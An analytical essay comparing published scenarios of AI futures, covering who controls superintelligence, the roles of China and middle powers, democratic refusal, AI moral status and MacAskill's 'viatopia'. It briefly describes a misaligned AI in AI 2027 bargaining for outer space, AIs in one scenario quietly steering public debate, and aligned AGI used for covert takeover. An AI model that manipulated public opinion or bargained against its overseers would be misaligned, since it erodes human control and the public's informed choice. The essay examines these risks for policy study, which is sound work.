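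The organisers chose these scenarios to expose dangers, so none is a simple success. In the most attractive future, which appears in the footnotes, governments everywhere ban AGI and superintelligence, and AI levels off just short of human ability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this would be hard to sustain, but that if it worked, it could be "highly prosperous" and much safer than a plateau that the next discovery might end.

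Their recommendations suggest that Canada would succeed if no single country or faction could dominate the others. They want to stop everyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. If Washington and Beijing won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that the two could join later. One participant noticed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands.

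Some participants had a more modest idea of success. They saw the United States as an ally and expected shared values to make an American superintelligence less dangerous. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, they suggested hoping "to be on their good side". Canada's safety would then depend on the goodwill of the US government.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also mention a superintelligence that several governments control through an international organisation, which would fill the same empty cell as Licensed Utopia. They don't develop it as a story, but they give a reason to want it. A faction that controlled both the army and the best AI could ignore a country's courts and elections. If rival military powers shared control of the AI, each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. Even citizens of established democracies might therefore be safer under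 international control.

This challenges Aschenbrenner's reliance on American institutions. But the organisation would depend on its members' ability to threaten each other, so a dispute within it could become a military crisis. An international faction might also capture the organisation, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge.

### Which futures are still missing?

Neither outside set includes a good future led by China. The closest is the Cognitive Revolution, in which a Chinese company gives away superintelligent models and people become healthier and richer, but an American company's AI is just as important. At the CIGI workshop, the group that discussed a Chinese superintelligence identified no benefits, and some of its members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group that discussed an American one also feared nuclear war, a military coup and permanent rule by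 a few people, but some of its members thought the AI might solve every problem.

Aschenbrenner's warnings about permanent dictatorship are a good reason to rate a Chinese-led future badly or to try to prevent it, but they don't justify leaving its details blank. A government that thought China might lead would want to know what could make the result more tolerable for everyone else. A scenario could start from Beijing's official goal of spreading AI through society and describe the guarantees China's neighbours would need.

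Countries other than the two powers shape the outcome in Licensed Utopia and Multipolar World, but only Europe gets a detailed role. Plan A recommends a deal "between all major world powers", as Axios reported, though most countries in its story are observers without a real vote. In the Arms Race scenario, India and Britain try to mediate, but the United States refuses China's terms. No country in Africa or Latin America plays a decisive part in any scenario examined here, though large developing countries would at least receive substantial revenue under Licensed Utopia's formula.

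Voters and legislatures also tend to get involved late. In the Cognitive Revolution, humanity stops in 2032 to decide what kind of future it wants. By then AIs run whole organisations, and many people have withdrawn from public life because they can no longer follow what is happening. Licensed Utopia includes a year of international debate before the treaty, but the debate is between governments and takes place after companies have built the AI.

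Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest a procedure that could start earlier. Scientists would estimate the benefits and risks of a proposed system, and a political process involving citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable. None of the scenarios examined here shows a public using such a procedure to choose the end state. A convincing one would have to hold the vote before any company, government or AI was able to steer public opinion, as the oversight committee in *AI 2027* might be.

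A permanent democratic refusal to build superintelligence, even if it could be built safely, is missing too. The MIRI agreement and the ban in the CIGI footnotes both last only until researchers can show that the technology is safe. Özcan and colleagues come nearest with their "AI-refusers", millions of people who limit their use of AI and support businesses that guarantee human service. But they are choosing for themselves and don't stop anyone else from developing AI.

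Such a refusal is hard to portray because a ban that nobody could repeal would be a form of lock-in. A democratic ban would have to let each generation vote again, so it could last only as long as people kept wanting it.

The future in which useful AI levels off is the best covered of these, since CIGI's AI Stall starts from much the same assumption as A Bright Winter. In AI Stall, anyone with a phone can use AI, and productivity jumps. But hackers and terrorists adopt it faster than defenders do, and cheap autonomous weapons spread. Stopping progress wouldn't be enough for a good ending, because much would depend on how quickly defenders used the AI that already existed.

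The interests of AI systems get even less attention. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill said that nobody has described a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings, and that he had "no clue" what it would look like. Some countries in the Cognitive Revolution give AIs formal rights, and children grow up thinking of them as creatures. Many of the AIs like solving hard mathematical problems, which sometimes takes resources that people need. Özcan and colleagues don't say which rights the AIs have or how anyone settles such conflicts.

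Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that a superintelligence might become conscious, but they set aside the question of its moral rights. The workshop group that discussed an American superintelligence agreed that a controllable system didn't need to be sentient and perhaps couldn't be. If such a system is sentient after all, every ending that depends on obedient AI has to be reconsidered, including Plan A's years of alignment research by AIs under guard. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI gets a share of outer space because it can bargain for one, and nobody asks whether it deserves it.

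### Why these futures might be missing

The clearest evidence for why these futures are missing comes from what the writers believe about superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out scenarios that end with AGI because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once. The *AI 2040* team thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it forever, so it had little reason to write about a permanent refusal to build it.

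There is also fairly good evidence that the intended audience influences these scenarios. RAND advises American officials and scores futures by American power. CFG writes for European policymakers and follows Europe through all five of its main stories. The notes from the Canadian workshop list the danger of middle powers getting caught between rival blocs. Writers may simply know their own region best, so this pattern doesn't prove that they tailor their futures to their readers. However, the Plan A team moved its ideas about distant space out of the main text partly to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington.

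The evidence that funding shaped the scenarios is much weaker. Cass-Beggs and da Mota disclose that CIGI has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie, but they report nothing to suggest that these funders influenced the scenarios. The Privy Council Office was more directly involved because it co-hosted the workshop. This might explain the focus on national security, although that was also the workshop's stated subject.

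Treating AI as a contest between two players leaves out other countries. The games that Root and others use have two players, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota's example of a frontier with few developers has one in the United States and one in China. This may be a fair simplification, because the two countries have so much of the world's compute. But it is less useful for studying a treaty, because countries that could never win a race can still host data centres, make essential equipment or refuse to enforce the rules.

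Writers may also prefer futures that make good stories. A 6–4 vote in a small committee is easier to dramatise than years of hearings in dozens of parliaments. But no author gives this reason, and A Bright Winter makes a plot out of a stock market crash. A better-documented reason is that RAND and CIGI deliberately chose extreme futures, which makes quiet ones less likely to appear.

### Keeping good options open

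Like Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, MacAskill thinks people need a vision of where AI is taking them, but he doesn't think it has to describe the final state. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he recommends aiming for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

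MacAskill argues against aiming for a utopia because people in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found many of their ideas horrifying. He also rejects the opposite approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. Superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to choose between, for example, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser and safer.

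MacAskill therefore looks for things that would help a society whatever its goals. The philosopher John Rawls listed similar things for individuals, including health, intelligence and freedom of thought. MacAskill's list for societies includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. One version of this approach is the "long reflection", an idea he has promoted with Toby Ord, in which a safe and stable world takes time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

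Forethought's *Better Futures* lists ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. By this standard, the secret division of space in *AI 2027* is a serious failure because nobody can reverse it, however rich people become. Plan A's long pause does much better. A permanent American hegemony, even a benevolent one, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would both do badly.

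The main objection is that this approach postpones the question of who decides. Somebody has to design the debates, judge which options are worth preserving, and decide when people have reflected long enough. MacAskill also wants the arrangements to be hard to overturn, which would give their designers lasting influence over everyone else.

*Viatopia and Buy-In* predicts that most people will be content once AI has met their needs, and it favours processes that "gently encourage society to converge" on a better world. This may be a realistic way to win support, but contented people might not notice who is encouraging them. In the Cognitive Revolution, AIs steer public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, and fewer and fewer people worry about this.

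Alignment doesn't answer the question either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the people who control an aligned AGI could use it to take over covertly or to manipulate everyone else into accepting them as leaders. They could also end the period of reflection whenever it seemed likely to lead to a conclusion they disliked.

MacAskill could reply that preventing autocracy answers part of the question, because it rules out a decision by one person or a small group. Agreeing on a procedure is also easier than agreeing on a final goal. For example, people with different religions can accept the same election. He calls his list provisional and leaves a concrete description of viatopia to later essays. The objection therefore shows that the idea is incomplete, but not that keeping options open is the wrong aim.

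Temporary commitments are one example of what remains to be worked out. Suppose governments divided the resources of the solar system for 20 years and agreed to renegotiate after that. This would leave more choices open than a permanent division. But if one country used its share to become far stronger than the others, it could refuse to give anything back when the 20 years ended.
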